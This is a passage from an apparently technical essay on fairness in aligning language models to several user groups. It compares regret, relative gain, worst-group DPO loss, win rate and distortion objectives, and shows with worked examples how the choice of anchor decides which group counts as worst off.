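This bias is larger for groups with little data. Suppose 16 responses are equally good for a group, and its reward model scores them with independent, normally distributed errors. If the errors have a standard deviation of 0.1, the highest score is about 0.18 too high on average. If the standard deviation is 0.5, as it might be with one twenty-fifth of the data, the highest score is about 0.88 too high. Mukherjee and colleagues found that a small minority's reward model can be poor, so a regret objective may give that minority extra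 weight. The minority may not benefit, because the extra training uses the same faulty rewards.

A developer can reduce the bias by splitting each group's comparisons in two, training π_k with a reward model fitted to one half, and measuring regret with a reward model fitted to the other. The second reward model has to score both π_k and the shared policy, because the two reward models have different offsets. This estimate of regret tends to be slightly too low, since π_k won't be the group's true best policy.

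Wang, Liu and Blanchet avoid training separate best models. They work with one learned reward function and a set of plausible alternatives close to it, rather than with groups. They minimise the largest regret over these alternatives, and estimate the best value for each prompt by taking a smoothed maximum over a sample of responses. In their tests, their method's gold reward peaked at 1.43, compared with 1.27 for group relative policy optimisation, 1.20 for PPO, and 0.79 for a method that maximises the worst-case reward. These results concern errors in a single reward, so they don't show that minimising regret treats groups more fairly. A developer could estimate each group's best value in the same way, but the highest reward in a sample rises with the sample's size, so every group would need the same sampled responses.

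It is also possible to bound regret without estimating M_k. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, train a policy that can respond differently to users in different groups, which may overlap. They compare it with every fixed mix of responses that stays within a given KL divergence of the reference policy. Their algorithm, which needs only one comparison per user, looks for a policy that no such mix beats by more than a small margin ε among any group's members. The margin is the probability of winning minus the probability of losing. They prove that each group's average utility is then below that of its best fixed mix by at most

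ε/(2σ(η) − 1) + (η/(4σ(η) − 2) − 1)·D_k.

Here η measures how sharply choices follow utility, on a scale where each person's utilities differ by at most 1. D_k measures disagreement within the group as the average amount by which members' own favourite responses beat the group's best mix. With η = 5, ε = 0.02 and D_k = 0.05, the shortfall is at most about 0.10. Adding a constant to anyone's utilities doesn't change this bound, but it would change the welfare ratios that the paper mainly studies.

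All groups can have small regret at once in this setting because the policy adapts to the user. If A and B in the running example had to share one policy, no algorithm could bring both regrets below 0.4.

### Relative gain and the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution

Using regret removes the offset, but the groups' rewards must still be in a common unit. If B's rewards doubled, B's regret would double under every policy, and the p that minimises the largest regret would rise from 0.2 to 0.33.

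Relative gain removes both by using a fallback value d_k as well as the best value:

ρ_k(π) = (J_k(π) − d_k)/(M_k − d_k).

Relative gain is 0 at the fallback and 1 at the group's best policy. Replacing r_k with a_k·r_k + c_k leaves it unchanged, because c_k cancels in both the numerator and the denominator, and a_k cancels between them. The group's regret, as a fraction of M_k − d_k, is 1 minus its relative gain. *Balancing Fairness and Efficiency in an Optimization Model* (2020) describes a related bargaining argument in which each party tries to keep its "relative concession" small.

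The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, from 1975, makes relative gains equal and as large as possible. On a graph of two parties' values, it is the furthest feasible point along the straight line from the disagreement point to the ideal point. Kalai and Smorodinsky proved that it is the only two-party solution that satisfies four axioms. Three are Nash's: Pareto optimality, symmetry, and invariance to the zero and unit of each party's scale. The fourth is individual monotonicity, which means new options can't hurt one party unless they raise the other party's best value.

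With the current answer S as the fallback, A can gain at most 3 and B at most 2.5. Their relative gains are equal at p ≈ 0.23, where each group gets about 85 per cent of its largest gain. With the refusal R as the fallback, they are equal at p = 0.33. Doubling B's rewards changes neither value of p.

This invariance helps when one group's annotators choose carelessly, which compresses that group's fitted rewards. As with Nash's solution, a KL penalty in reward units would undo the invariance, so the developer should limit the KL divergence directly, including when computing M_k.

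Insisting on equal relative gains can be wasteful when there are three or more groups. Suppose A and B want different answers, each of which is worthless to the other, while C is equally happy with both. An equal mix gives A and B half of their largest gains and C all of its own. Limiting C to half would help nobody. *Implementing the Lexicographic Maxmin Bargaining Solution* (Goel and Krishnaswamy, 2018) includes a three-party case where the equal-gain solution gives everyone one half, although another outcome is better for someone and worse for nobody. Maximising the smallest relative gain allows C to get more than half, and leximin's tie-breaking rule requires this.

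### Four fairness criteria as bargaining solutions

*Maximin Relative Improvement*, by Han, Banerjee and Sun, applies this theory to predictors that serve several groups. It defines a group's utility as the negative of its average prediction loss. The fallback is a simple baseline predictor, such as one that predicts the average income for everybody, and the ideal point comes from the best predictor for each group alone.

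In this mapping, minimising the largest group loss is the Rawlsian solution, which maximises the lowest utility. Maximising the smallest gain over the baseline is the egalitarian solution. Minimising the largest regret is the equal-loss solution. Maximising the smallest relative gain, which they call relative improvement, is the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution. The table summarises their comparison of axioms for two groups and includes Nash's solution.

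| Solution | Pareto optimality | Unaffected by each group's unit | Individual monotonicity | Strong monotonicity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kalai-Smorodinsky | full | yes | yes | no |
| Nash | full | yes | no | no |
| Egalitarian | weak | no | yes | yes |
| Equal loss | weak | no | no | only if each group's best value stays the same |

Strong monotonicity, described earlier for the egalitarian solution, means that new options never hurt anyone if the fallback stays the same. All four solutions are symmetric and unaffected by adding a constant to one group's values. The Kalai-Smorodinsky and equal-loss solutions violate Nash's remaining axiom, independence of irrelevant alternatives, because removing an outcome that the rule didn't pick can lower a group's best value.

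Han and colleagues leave the Rawlsian solution out of the table because it differs from the egalitarian and equal-loss solutions only in its reference point. That difference is crucial for learned rewards, because the offset affects only the Rawlsian solution among the five. Prediction loss doesn't have this problem, because a loss of zero means perfect prediction for every group.

With more than two groups, no solution satisfies all four of Kalai and Smorodinsky's axioms. Han and colleagues therefore use the leximin version, which keeps full Pareto optimality but satisfies only a modified form of individual monotonicity.

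### What happened in the income data

Han and colleagues tested the criteria on the 2018 American Community Survey by predicting the log income of full-time workers. In North Dakota, with age as the only input, the best predictor for non-white workers improved on the baseline about ten times as much as the best predictor for white workers did. Minimising the largest regret gave relative improvements of −74 per cent for white workers and 82 per cent for non-white workers. Maximising the smallest relative improvement gave both groups 57 per cent.

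We can check the first result by hand. If the largest possible improvement is 1 unit for white workers, it is about 10 units for non-white workers. The regret, or shortfall from the group's best, is then 1.74 units for white workers and 1.8 for non-white workers, which is equal apart from rounding. Equalising regrets left white workers with worse predictions than the baseline. If gains in units had been equalised instead, neither group could have gained more than 1 unit, which is all of the white workers' potential improvement but only a tenth of the non-white workers'.

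Hawaii was a less extreme case. Age was about 3.5 times as useful for white workers there, and minimising the largest regret gave them 78 per cent of their possible improvement and non-white workers 24 per cent of theirs. In 26 per cent of 400 combinations of state, grouping and input, one group's possible improvement was more than twice the other's. Adding inputs narrowed the gap, but with four inputs, white workers' possible improvement in North Dakota was still only about a third of non-white workers'.

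Like the egalitarian objective, the relative criterion can't leave a group below an available baseline, because the baseline itself scores zero. This guarantee and the cancellation of offsets and units both carry over to language models, with the reference policy as the baseline.

The evidence applies less well to language models. Han and colleagues used linear predictors, so they could calculate each group's best predictor exactly and trace the frontier with 10,001 weightings of the two groups. With a language model, each weighting could require another training run. For nonlinear predictors, they instead adjust the group weights during training, multiplying each weight by exp(−t·ρ_k) for a small step size t and then rescaling, so that the group with the lowest relative improvement gains influence. A developer could do the same with reward models. But Han and colleagues say that their statistical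 guarantees don't extend to models with more parameters than the data can determine. Income surveys also can't show how much potential gains differ between groups of language model users.

Their error bound is inversely proportional to the possible improvement of the group with the least to gain. For example, if a group can gain only 0.1 units and the developer underestimates this by 0.05, a gain of 0.04 looks like 80 per cent of the possible gain instead of 40 per cent.

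### Choosing the baseline

Relative gain depends on the fallback used as the baseline. Han and colleagues recommend a baseline with a clear meaning, fixed before any optimisation, such as the average outcome or the most common class. The baseline can also be an existing model that uses less information, if it represents the situation before the new model is introduced. They note that changing the baseline changes the bargaining problem, so trying several baselines does not test whether a result is robust.

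They advise against a baseline that is already a compromise between groups, such as a predictor trained on everyone's pooled data. The difference between that baseline and a group's best predictor would not measure the group's total possible gain, because it would also reflect the earlier compromise. A group that the compromise already suited would have no reason to bargain.

This advice counts against using the reference policy as the baseline, since developers usually train it on pooled example answers. If that policy is already the best available for one group, the group's relative gain has a denominator of zero. A refusal is a simpler baseline and less of a compromise, but, as described earlier, its reward scores are unreliable and it does little to protect what each group already has.

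### Groups with expensive preferences

The main objection to regret is that it favours groups whose best outcome is very good for them, even when that outcome is useless to everyone else. Suppose answer U gives groups A and B a gain of 1 each over the fallback, while answer V gives neither any gain. Every rule in the table below would choose U. Now suppose A develops a taste for V, so that V gives A a gain of 3 but still gives B nothing. The table shows the groups' gains if the policy can mix the two answers.

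| Objective | A's gain | B's gain |
|---|---|---|
| Largest smallest gain | 1 | 1 |
| Largest product of gains | 1.5 | 0.75 |
| Largest smallest relative gain | 1.8 | 0.6 |
| Smallest largest regret | 2.33 | 0.33 |
| Largest sum of gains | 3 | 0 |

B loses two thirds of its gain under minimax regret, even though its preferences haven't changed. Political philosophers call this the problem of expensive tastes. Minimax regret also gives groups an incentive to exaggerate. If A's annotators pick V over U in every comparison, the fitted difference in reward can grow very large, which strengthens A's claim.

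A defender of regret can reply that A's preference may reflect a need. Some users might want long, heavily sourced medical answers because they manage a rare illness, and brief answers would leave them much worse off. The developer can't tell such a need from an extravagant taste using comparisons alone, and would need to know why A prefers V before discounting A's claim.

Relative gain partly solves this problem. If A's rewards for all answers tripled, its relative gains would stay the same, so a group can't influence the policy by exaggerating all its rewards equally. It can still do so by exaggerating how much it likes one favourite. When A's largest gain rises from 1 to 3, answer U falls from 100 to 33 per cent of A's largest gain, and the policy moves towards V. B ends up with less than before, but more than under minimax regret.

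The developer could also calculate each group's best value using only policies that leave every other group at or above its fallback. This restriction makes no difference in the table, because V leaves B exactly at its fallback. If V left B 1 unit below its fallback, the restriction would reduce A's largest gain from 3 to 2, and under relative gain B would keep 0.67 instead of 0.5.

Both measures can also understate a group's disadvantage. Suppose some users write in a language that the model barely handles, and even a policy trained only for them would help them little. Their regret is small under almost any policy, so they appear nearly satisfied under minimax regret. Under relative gain, they could receive 90 per cent of their possible improvement and still have a poor model.

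Finally, relative gain doesn't account for how much each group stands to gain. Suppose ten groups each have a different favourite answer and gain nothing from the others. One group would gain 100 units from its favourite, and the other nine would gain 1 unit each from theirs. Equalising relative gains gives each answer a probability of 10 per cent, so the expected total gain is 10.9 units, whereas always choosing the first group's favourite would yield 100. *Balancing Fairness and Efficiency in an Optimization Model* warns of such losses and notes that the axioms behind the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution assume that people's utilities can't be compared. The loss of 89.1 units is a good reason to reject relative gain if the groups' units are comparable. Otherwise the total has no meaning, and the first group's 100 may only reflect annotators who chose more consistently.

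## Worst-group objectives that need no reward level

Some methods score each group using only reward differences, or the probability that its members pick one response over another, so the offset c_k does not affect the scores. But a maximin objective still treats groups with equal scores as equally well off, so each of these methods has its own zero point.

### Training on the worst-fitted group

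Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, extend direct preference optimisation (DPO) to several groups. DPO fits the policy's implied rewards to people's choices. For a comparison in which y+ beat y−, the implied reward gap is

m = β·log(π(y+|x)/π_ref(y+|x)) − β·log(π(y−|x)/π_ref(y−|x)).

Group k's loss, L_k(π), is the average of −log σ(m) over its comparisons. The objective is to make the largest group loss as small as possible. Training repeats three steps, where N_k of the N comparisons come from group k:

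1. Draw a comparison at random and note its group k.
2. Multiply that group's weight α_k by exp(s·(N/N_k)·loss), where s is a small step size, then rescale all the weights so that they add up to 1.
3. Update the policy to reduce the loss on this comparison, multiplying the size of the update by α_k·N/N_k.

The factor N/N_k makes up for drawing small groups less often. A group gains weight while its loss stays high, so the policy trains on it more.

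Each prompt also includes a group label, so the policy can answer each group differently. With enough capacity, it could respond optimally to every group, which would satisfy a maximin objective whatever the offsets. The weights then mainly determine which group gets the most training, rather than resolving a conflict between groups.

Ramesh and colleagues first tested the method on two artificial groups. It lowered the worst group's loss compared with ordinary training, but when the groups differed only in size, giving the smaller group's comparisons more weight did nearly as well. They then fine-tuned Gemma-2B, a small language model, on survey answers from Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan. They used identity preference optimisation (IPO), which replaces DPO's loss with the squared distance between the gap in log-ratios and a fixed target. Over five runs, the worst-group version had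 a lower loss and higher accuracy for the worst-fitted country than ordinary IPO, and it narrowed the gap between countries.

### Why the worst fit can belong to the group with least at stake

Under the reference policy, m is 0 for every comparison, so every group's DPO loss is log 2, or about 0.69 with natural logarithms. Minimising the largest group loss is therefore the same as maximising the smallest reduction from that value. The reference policy provides the common zero point, but the gains measured from it are improvements in predicting each group's preferences, not in reward.

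Some groups' choices are much harder to predict than others'. If the true reward gap in every comparison is d, even a perfectly fitted policy has an expected loss of

−σ(d)·log σ(d) − σ(−d)·log σ(−d).

For a group with a gap of 0.5, the annotators pick the better answer 62 per cent of the time and the loss can't fall below 0.66. With a gap of 3, they pick it 95 per cent of the time and the loss can fall to 0.19. When the policy fits both groups perfectly, the nearly indifferent group still has the higher loss and looks worst off, although it has less to lose from getting the other answer.

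The objective also stops improving the fit for the decisive group very early. A policy that predicts the group will pick its preferred answer 52 per cent of the time, instead of the true 95 per cent, already has a loss below 0.66 for that group. The indifferent group's weight keeps growing even when both groups are perfectly fitted. With a step size of 0.01, its ratio to the decisive group's weight then grows by a factor of about 110 over 1,000 updates.

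Ramesh and colleagues' experiments barely test this problem. Their survey data always marked a country's most common answer as the winner, so a flexible enough model could have reached zero loss for every country. In one of their artificial tests, however, better fit came with lower welfare. The worst-group version of IPO had a lower worst-group loss than ordinary IPO, but a larger worst-group "reward error", the true reward lost by choosing the answer that the trained policy ranks highest. Ramesh and colleagues attribute the larger error to overfitting.

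They also suggest mixing the worst-group loss with the average loss. With two groups and the two losses weighted equally, each group keeps at least a quarter of the total weight, which limits how much an unpredictable group can dominate training.

Without group labels, the worst-group loss can prevent any learning. Suppose that groups A and B in the running example compare only P and Q, that β = 1, and that the reference policy gives the two answers equally often. Making Q more likely raises B's loss above 0.69, and making P more likely raises A's above 0.69. The reference policy therefore minimizes the larger of the two losses.

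### Subtracting the lowest attainable loss

One remedy is to subtract each group's lowest attainable loss, L*_k, and minimise the largest excess, L_k(π) − L*_k. The same problem arose in language modelling. *Distributionally Robust Language Modeling* (2019) reports that a worst-case objective with the ordinary loss made models focus almost entirely on hard topics such as long news stories. The paper subtracts a baseline for each topic, so that the objective measures performance relative to the topic's difficulty.

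*Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust Machine Learning under Distribution Shift* (2022) gives an example with one noiseless data source, one noisy source and two candidate predictors. Minimising the largest loss selects a predictor whose largest excess loss is 0.21, while minimising the largest excess loss selects one where it is 0.03.

For DPO, the excess loss measures how far the policy's predicted choice probabilities are from the group's actual ones. At the reference policy, the excess is 0.03 for the group with a reward gap of 0.5 and 0.50 for the group with a gap of 3. Training therefore now begins with the decisive group. A perfect fit gives both groups an excess of zero.

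In the example with P and Q, A's lowest loss is 0.37 and B's is 0.66. Their excess losses are equal when the policy gives P 36 per cent of the time. The penalised regret objective in the previous section gave 34 per cent under the same conditions. The results are close because both objectives measure each group from its own best policy. Subtracting the loss floor therefore tends to favour groups with strong preferences, as regret does.

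Brodkey and colleagues similarly criticise the worst-group loss because it controls only the largest loss, so a group with a smaller loss can remain far from its own optimum. Minimising the largest excess over each group's floor, the lowest loss that group can reach, bounds every group's distance from its optimum, provided the developer knows the floors.

Konti, Tschand and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Across Heterogeneous Feature Spaces with Group Robustness*, estimate such floors for medical predictions, where patients who had less informative tests are harder to classify. They train models on part of each group's data and measure the loss on the rest. They choose the type of model by splitting the training part again, because choosing and evaluating it on the same patients would make the estimated floor too low.

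A floor set too high understates a group's excess loss, so training gives the group too little weight. This could easily happen to a minority with few comparisons, because a model trained only on those comparisons will predict new choices poorly. Konti and colleagues therefore lower each estimated floor by a margin that reflects its uncertainty. The margin is larger for smaller groups, which tends to give them more weight. An error shared by all the floors doesn't matter, since it shifts every group's excess loss equally.

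Their full method reduced the worst group's excess loss by up to 95 per cent compared with existing methods. It also changes how groups share what the model learns, so this figure doesn't isolate the effect of subtracting the floor.

### Win rate against the reference policy

A developer can avoid both the reward model and the loss by asking each group's annotators to compare responses from the new policy with responses from the reference policy. Group k's win rate is

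W_k(π) = probability that group k prefers a response from π to one from π_ref.

With 1,600 independent comparisons per group, the standard error of each group's win rate is at most 1.25 percentage points. To train on the win rate, the developer needs new annotations as the policy changes, or a model that predicts them.

*Preference learning made easy* (2025) argues that win rate is the only evaluation that can matter when a developer has only preference data. This is a good reason to prefer win rate to a training loss or an arbitrary reward level, but two groups with win rates of 70 per cent may still not be equally well served.

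If π is the reference policy, every group's win rate is one half, as long as ties count as half a win. The reference policy is the anchor, as in the egalitarian bargaining solution, but the win rate compresses large gains. Under the Bradley-Terry model, raising a response's reward from 0 to 1 unit above its opponent's adds 23 percentage points to its win rate, while raising it from 3 to 4 units above adds only 3.

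In the running example, suppose the reference policy always gives the current answer, S. The table shows how often each group prefers the new answers over S.

| | P | Q |
|---|---|---|
| Group A | 73% | 95% |
| Group B | 92% | 88% |

Maximising the lowest win rate produces a policy that gives P 27 per cent of the time, and both groups prefer this new policy 89 per cent of the time. Equalising reward gains from the same reference policy produced one that gave P 40 per cent of the time. The new policy gives Q more often because B's half-unit loss from Q lowers its win rate by only 4 points, while A's two-unit gain raises its win rate by 22 points.

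The log-sigmoid transformation also flattens large gains over the reference, but it keeps penalising large losses. Win rate flattens both, so it can hide serious harm. Suppose a new policy's response is 1 unit better than the reference response 80 per cent of the time and 6 units worse the rest. Its win rate is about 59 per cent, although the average reward has fallen by 0.4 units.

Win rate also depends on how consistently people choose. If B's annotators became more careless and their reward gaps halved, B would prefer P to S only 78 per cent of the time. B would then look worse off, and the policy would give P 83 per cent of the time instead of 27.

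### Groupwise exploitability

The developer can also compare the policy with the strongest available opponent instead of a fixed one. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (Khalaf, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses this idea to choose the mixture of existing language models with the highest minimum win rate over all groups and opponents. This minimum can't exceed 50 per cent, because the opponent could be an identical mixture.

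One experiment used votes from the public chatbot arena LMArena, with users divided into four groups by the language of their prompts. The method for pooled votes selected only Gemini 2.5 Pro. The worst-group method selected a mixture of four models and raised the lowest group's win rate on held-out votes, though the best-served groups did modestly worse. These results concern mixtures of finished models, so they don't show how well the objective would work for fine-tuning.

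Brodkey and colleagues' regret guarantee, described in the previous section, relies on a similar measure. A group's exploitability is the largest margin by which any fixed mix of responses q within the KL limit beats the policy among the group's members:

Expl_k(π) = max over q of [P_k(q beats π) − P_k(π beats q)].

The value can be negative, because a policy that adapts to its users may beat every fixed mix.

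Exploitability compares the policy with each group's strongest alternative, much as regret does, but it uses choice probabilities instead of reward. If A and B must share one policy and there is no KL limit, the policy that minimises the larger of their two exploitabilities gives P 24 per cent of the time. Each group then has an exploitability of about 0.19, which means the policy wins about 41 per cent of comparisons with that group's favourite answer.

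The bound on each group's exploitability under Brodkey and colleagues' adaptive policy shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of comparisons from that group and grows slowly with the number of groups.

### Distortion and its assumption about utilities

To connect exploitability with welfare, Brodkey and colleagues use distortion, which Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, adapted from voting theory. Welfare here is a group's average utility. For group k,

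distortion = welfare under the group's best fixed mix / welfare under the trained policy.

A distortion of 1 means that the policy matches the best fixed mix, and a distortion of 2 means that it provides half as much welfare. Brodkey and colleagues assume that every utility lies between 0 and 1 and that choices follow a Bradley-Terry model with sharpness η. With enough data, every group's distortion is then at most

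(η/2)·(e^η + 1)/(e^η − 1).

The bound is about 1.08 for η = 1 and 2.53 for η = 5. It stays above 1 because members of a group can differ, and one comparison per person doesn't show how much each of them cares.

For example, let η = 5 and suppose that 20 per cent of users value one special answer at 1 and all others at 0. The remaining 80 per cent value the special answer at 0 and all others at 0.1. Every pair of answers splits the group almost exactly in half, so the comparisons don't identify the special answer, even though its average utility is 0.20, compared with 0.08 for any other answer. Gölz and colleagues use examples of this kind to prove that no method can guarantee a lower worst-case distortion from one comparison per user. Fine-tuning on a single reward function can do much worse, with a distortion that grows exponentially in η under some KL limits.

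Brodkey and colleagues tested their algorithm on 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees. They simulated one comparison per person and evaluated six overlapping groups, including women, people aged 45 or over, and people who work from home. The table gives the worst group's distortion, averaged over repeated runs.

| Policy | Mean worst-group distortion |
|---|---|
| Adapts to group membership | 1.08 |
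| Equal chance of each coffee, no training | 1.12 |
| Same algorithm without group information | 1.25 |
| Nash learning from human feedback | 1.28 |

Nash learning from human feedback looks for a single mix that no other mix beats in the pooled comparisons. Both policies trained without group information served their worst group less well than a random coffee would have. The main comparison, 1.08 against 1.28, largely measures the benefit of serving different groups different coffees. Brodkey and colleagues chose some groups because their tastes differed from the population's, which makes a large benefit more likely.

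The distortion figures depend on where zero utility is set. Someone who values two answers at 0 and 0.1 makes the same choices as someone who values them at 0.9 and 1, but the ratio of the better answer's utility to the worse one's is infinite for the first person and 1.11 for the second. Gölz and colleagues note that without some limit on utilities, the worst-case distortion would be infinite. Limiting utilities to the range from 0 to 1 gives everyone a common zero that can't be inferred from the comparisons.

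In the coffee study, Brodkey and colleagues converted each rating r from 1 to 5 into a utility of (r − 1)/4, and they acknowledge that the results depend on giving the lowest rating a utility of zero. Using r/5 instead would preserve every comparison, but it could change which group has the highest distortion, as in this invented case:

| Group | Best welfare, (r − 1)/4 | Actual welfare, (r − 1)/4 | Distortion, (r − 1)/4 | Distortion, r/5 |
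|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.30 | 0.24 | 1.25 | 1.12 |
| Y | 0.80 | 0.66 | 1.21 | 1.15 |

The algorithm never uses these utilities, so the change of scale wouldn't affect the policy it learns from a given set of comparisons. But a developer who used worst-group distortion to choose between trained policies would again rely on an assumed zero point.

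## How the anchor decides which group counts as worst off

In the four-answer example, a developer has to decide how often the model gives P, which group B prefers, and Q, which group A prefers. The table shows the policy that maximizes each objective when there is no KL penalty. Values are on the scale where a refusal scores 0 for both groups. The last three columns show which group would count as worse off if the model always gave the current answer S, always gave P or always gave Q.

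| Objective | Probability of P | A's value | B's value | Worse off at S | Worse off at P | Worse off at Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest smallest gain over the refusal | 1 | 3.00 | 2.50 | B | B | B |
| Largest smallest gain over the average of the four answers | 0.65 | 3.70 | 2.33 | B | A | B |
| Largest smallest gain over the current answer | 0.40 | 4.20 | 2.20 | tie | A | B |
| Largest smallest relative gain, from the refusal | 0.33 | 4.33 | 2.17 | B | A | B |
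| Largest lowest win rate against the current answer | 0.27 | 4.46 | 2.14 | tie | A | B |
| Largest smallest relative gain, from the current answer | 0.23 | 4.54 | 2.12 | tie | A | B |
| Smallest largest regret | 0.20 | 4.60 | 2.10 | A | A | B |
| Nash's product, from either fallback | 0 | 5.00 | 2.00 | – | – | – |
| Sum | 0 | 5.00 | 2.00 | – | – | – |

Depending on the anchor, the same comparisons between answers can lead to a policy that gives P always, never, or some of the time. The choice matters more to A, whose value ranges from 3 to 5, than to B, whose value ranges from 2 to 2.5.

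### Working for three of the rows

If the model gives P with probability p and Q otherwise, A's value is 5 − 2p and B's is 2 + 0.5p. Each objective in the first seven rows converts these two values into scores and selects the p at which the scores are equal, or p = 1 if B's score is still lower than A's at that point.

For gains over the current answer, subtract 2 from A's value and 0 from B's:

3 − 2p = 2 + 0.5p, so p = 0.4, and each group gains 2.2.

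For relative gain from the refusal, divide each value by the group's best value, which is 5 for A and 2.5 for B:

1 − 0.4p = 0.8 + 0.2p, so p = 0.33, and each group gets 87 per cent of its largest gain.

For win rates against the current answer, use the percentages from the previous section, with one more decimal place:

95.3 − 22.2p = 88.1 + 4.3p, so p = 0.27, and both groups prefer the new policy 89 per cent of the time.

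Nash's product and the sum both select Q because moving from Q to P lowers A's reward by 2 units and raises B's by only half a unit. The product of gains falls from 6 to 2.5 when measured from the current answer, and from 10 to 7.5 when measured from the refusal.

### When two groups swap places

Suppose the developer has trained a model that always gives P. If the refusal is the zero point, A has gained 3 and B has gained 2.5, so B counts as worse off. If the current answer is the zero point, A has gained 1 and B has gained 2.5, so A counts as worse off. The model and both groups' preferences are the same in both calculations.

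In general, group i is worse off than group j when J_i − b_i is smaller than J_j − b_j, which we can rearrange as

J_i − J_j < b_i − b_j.

Two sets of anchors therefore rank groups i and j in opposite orders when J_i − J_j lies between the two sets' values of b_i − b_j. The groups' offsets add the same amount, c_i − c_j, to all three differences, so they don't affect this condition. Relative gain and win rate do more than subtract a constant, so the developer has to compare those scores directly.

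In the example, b_A − b_B is 0 for the refusal, 1.375 for the average of the four answers, 2 for the current answer and 2.5 for regret. B is worse off when J_A − J_B is above the anchor difference, and A is worse off when it is below. Always giving P makes J_A − J_B equal to 0.5, so B is worse off under the refusal anchor and A is worse off under the other three. Always giving Q makes it 3, so B is worse off under all four. A policy that gives P with probability p and Q otherwise has J_A − J_B = 3 − 2.5p. When p is above 0.4, B is worse off under the refusal anchor and A is worse off under the current-answer anchor.

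With more than two groups, a swap in the ranking affects a maximin objective only if it changes which group is lowest. Two groups in the middle can change places without affecting training.

A reversal is more likely when the two anchor differences are far apart. For the refusal and the current model, the distance between them is

[J_i(current) − J_i(refusal)] − [J_j(current) − J_j(refusal)],

which is how much more the current model has already done for group i than for group j. Here the current answer is 2 units better than a refusal for A and no better for B. An anchor at the refusal counts those 2 units as something A has received, and an anchor at the current answer doesn't count them at all. The two anchors are therefore most likely to disagree when the current model already serves one group well and another group badly, which is also when a developer is most likely to want a maximin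 objective.

Gains and regret can disagree about which group is worst off when the groups' largest possible gains differ, because the distance between the two measures' anchor differences equals the difference between those gains. The income predictions in *Maximin Relative Improvement* suggest that such differences can be common. The two groups' possible improvements were within a factor of 1.25 of each other in only 27 per cent of the 400 combinations of state, grouping and input. When the groups were racial and householder status was the only input, one group's possible improvement was more than twice the other's in 86 per cent of states.

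In North Dakota, knowing workers' education improved income predictions about three times as much for women as for men. If we set the men's largest possible improvement at 1 unit and the women's at 3, men are worse off by gains whenever women gain more than men do. Women are worse off by regret unless they gain at least 2 units more than men. So if a predictor helps women more than men, but by less than 2 units, men are worse off by gains and women are worse off by regret.

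Economists also get different answers about who is worst off depending on how they measure well-being. In *Does the Choice of Well-Being Measure Matter Empirically?*, Decancq and Neumann (2014) applied five measures to German survey data for 2010, including income, life satisfaction and a composite index. Less than 1 per cent of people were in the bottom tenth on all five, compared with the 10 per cent that perfect agreement would have produced. The measures differ in their definitions of well-being as well as their zero points, so the result doesn't show how often changing the anchor alone would change who counts as worst off.

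### A third option that nobody plans to use

The anchor can also reverse the ranking of the answers. If the model must always give the same answer, an anchor at the refusal favours P, whose lowest gain is 2.5, compared with 2 for Q. An anchor at the current answer favours Q, whose lowest gain is 2, compared with 1 for P. The ranking of P and Q depends on the groups' rewards for R or S, although the developer doesn't plan to use either. A group can even get a better model because it likes an answer that the model never gives, as the earlier example with the refusal showed.

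Every objective in the table except the sum therefore violates strict independence, which requires the ranking of two policies to depend only on the group values under those two policies. Nash's independence axiom differs because it concerns only the removal of options that the rule didn't pick. A maximin objective with a fixed anchor satisfies Nash's axiom because each policy's score doesn't depend on which other policies are available.

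Regret violates both conditions. Suppose training could also produce an answer T, which A values at 5.5 and B at 0. None of the objectives below leads to a policy that produces T, but making T available changes three of the policies.

| Anchor | Probability of P without T | Probability of P with T |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 1 | 1 |
| Current answer | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Average of all available answers | 0.65 | 0.32 |
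| Median of all available answers | 0.60 | 0 |
| Each group's best value (regret) | 0.20 | 0 |

T raises A's best value from 5 to 5.5, so A's regret rises under every policy. T also raises A's average and median and lowers B's, so A looks worse off with either as the anchor. A developer could avoid this by fixing the pool of answers in advance.

Anderson and Zachary (2022), in *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty*, study the same problem in infrastructure planning, where possible future scenarios take the place of groups. They prove that if an option is the single best one in some scenario, a planner can always make it the minimax-regret choice by adding a suitable extra option that the rule doesn't pick. In the example, if the model has to give a single answer, minimax regret picks Q. If we follow their construction and add an answer worth 5 to B and nothing to A, the rule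 picks P instead.

Britain's National Grid has used minimax regret to decide which parts of the electricity network to reinforce. In one of Anderson and Zachary's invented examples, the rule picks only project Y when X, Y and Z are available, but both X and Y when Z is withdrawn. They warn that firms bidding for projects could exploit this. Their proof also covers regret measured from the mean of the available options, but not from the median. Extreme scores affect the median less, but it can still change a lot when someone adds an option, as the table shows.

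Regret does satisfy weaker conditions, including independence of never strictly optimal alternatives, which *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions* (2026) uses. Applied to groups, this condition requires that new options leave the choice among the old ones unchanged as long as every group still has one of its favourites among the old ones. It doesn't cover T, because A prefers T to everything else. A developer who uses regret therefore needs to worry only about new options that some group prefers to every old one. These may be common in fine-tuning, since relaxing the KL limit or starting from a more capable model can give each group a better favourite.

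Comparing finished models two at a time by regret can even lead the developer in a circle. Anderson and Zachary give an example with three options and three scenarios, and a simple version works for three groups:

| | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Group 2 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Group 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

If only X and Y are available, the largest regret is 2 for X and 1 for Y, so the developer picks Y. Z beats Y and X beats Z by the same margin. A team that compared each new checkpoint only with the current favourite could therefore end up back at the model it started with. A fixed anchor prevents this by giving each model a single score.

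### Broken condition or missing information?

Strict independence requires the ranking of two policies to ignore any third. A developer who accepts it and has only comparisons to work from gives up on protecting the worst-off group. Comparisons don't reveal each group's level, and without levels, the theorem by d'Aspremont and Gevers leaves only ranking by the sum of the groups' rewards. Anderson and Zachary prove a similar result for regret. They show that any continuous rule that never favours higher regrets, and whose ranking of two options ignores a third, must minimise a weighted sum of costs. Strict independence still seems reasonable because what people would have received under a third policy doesn't affect how well they fare under the other two, so a developer who knew each group's level could compare two policies without looking at a third.

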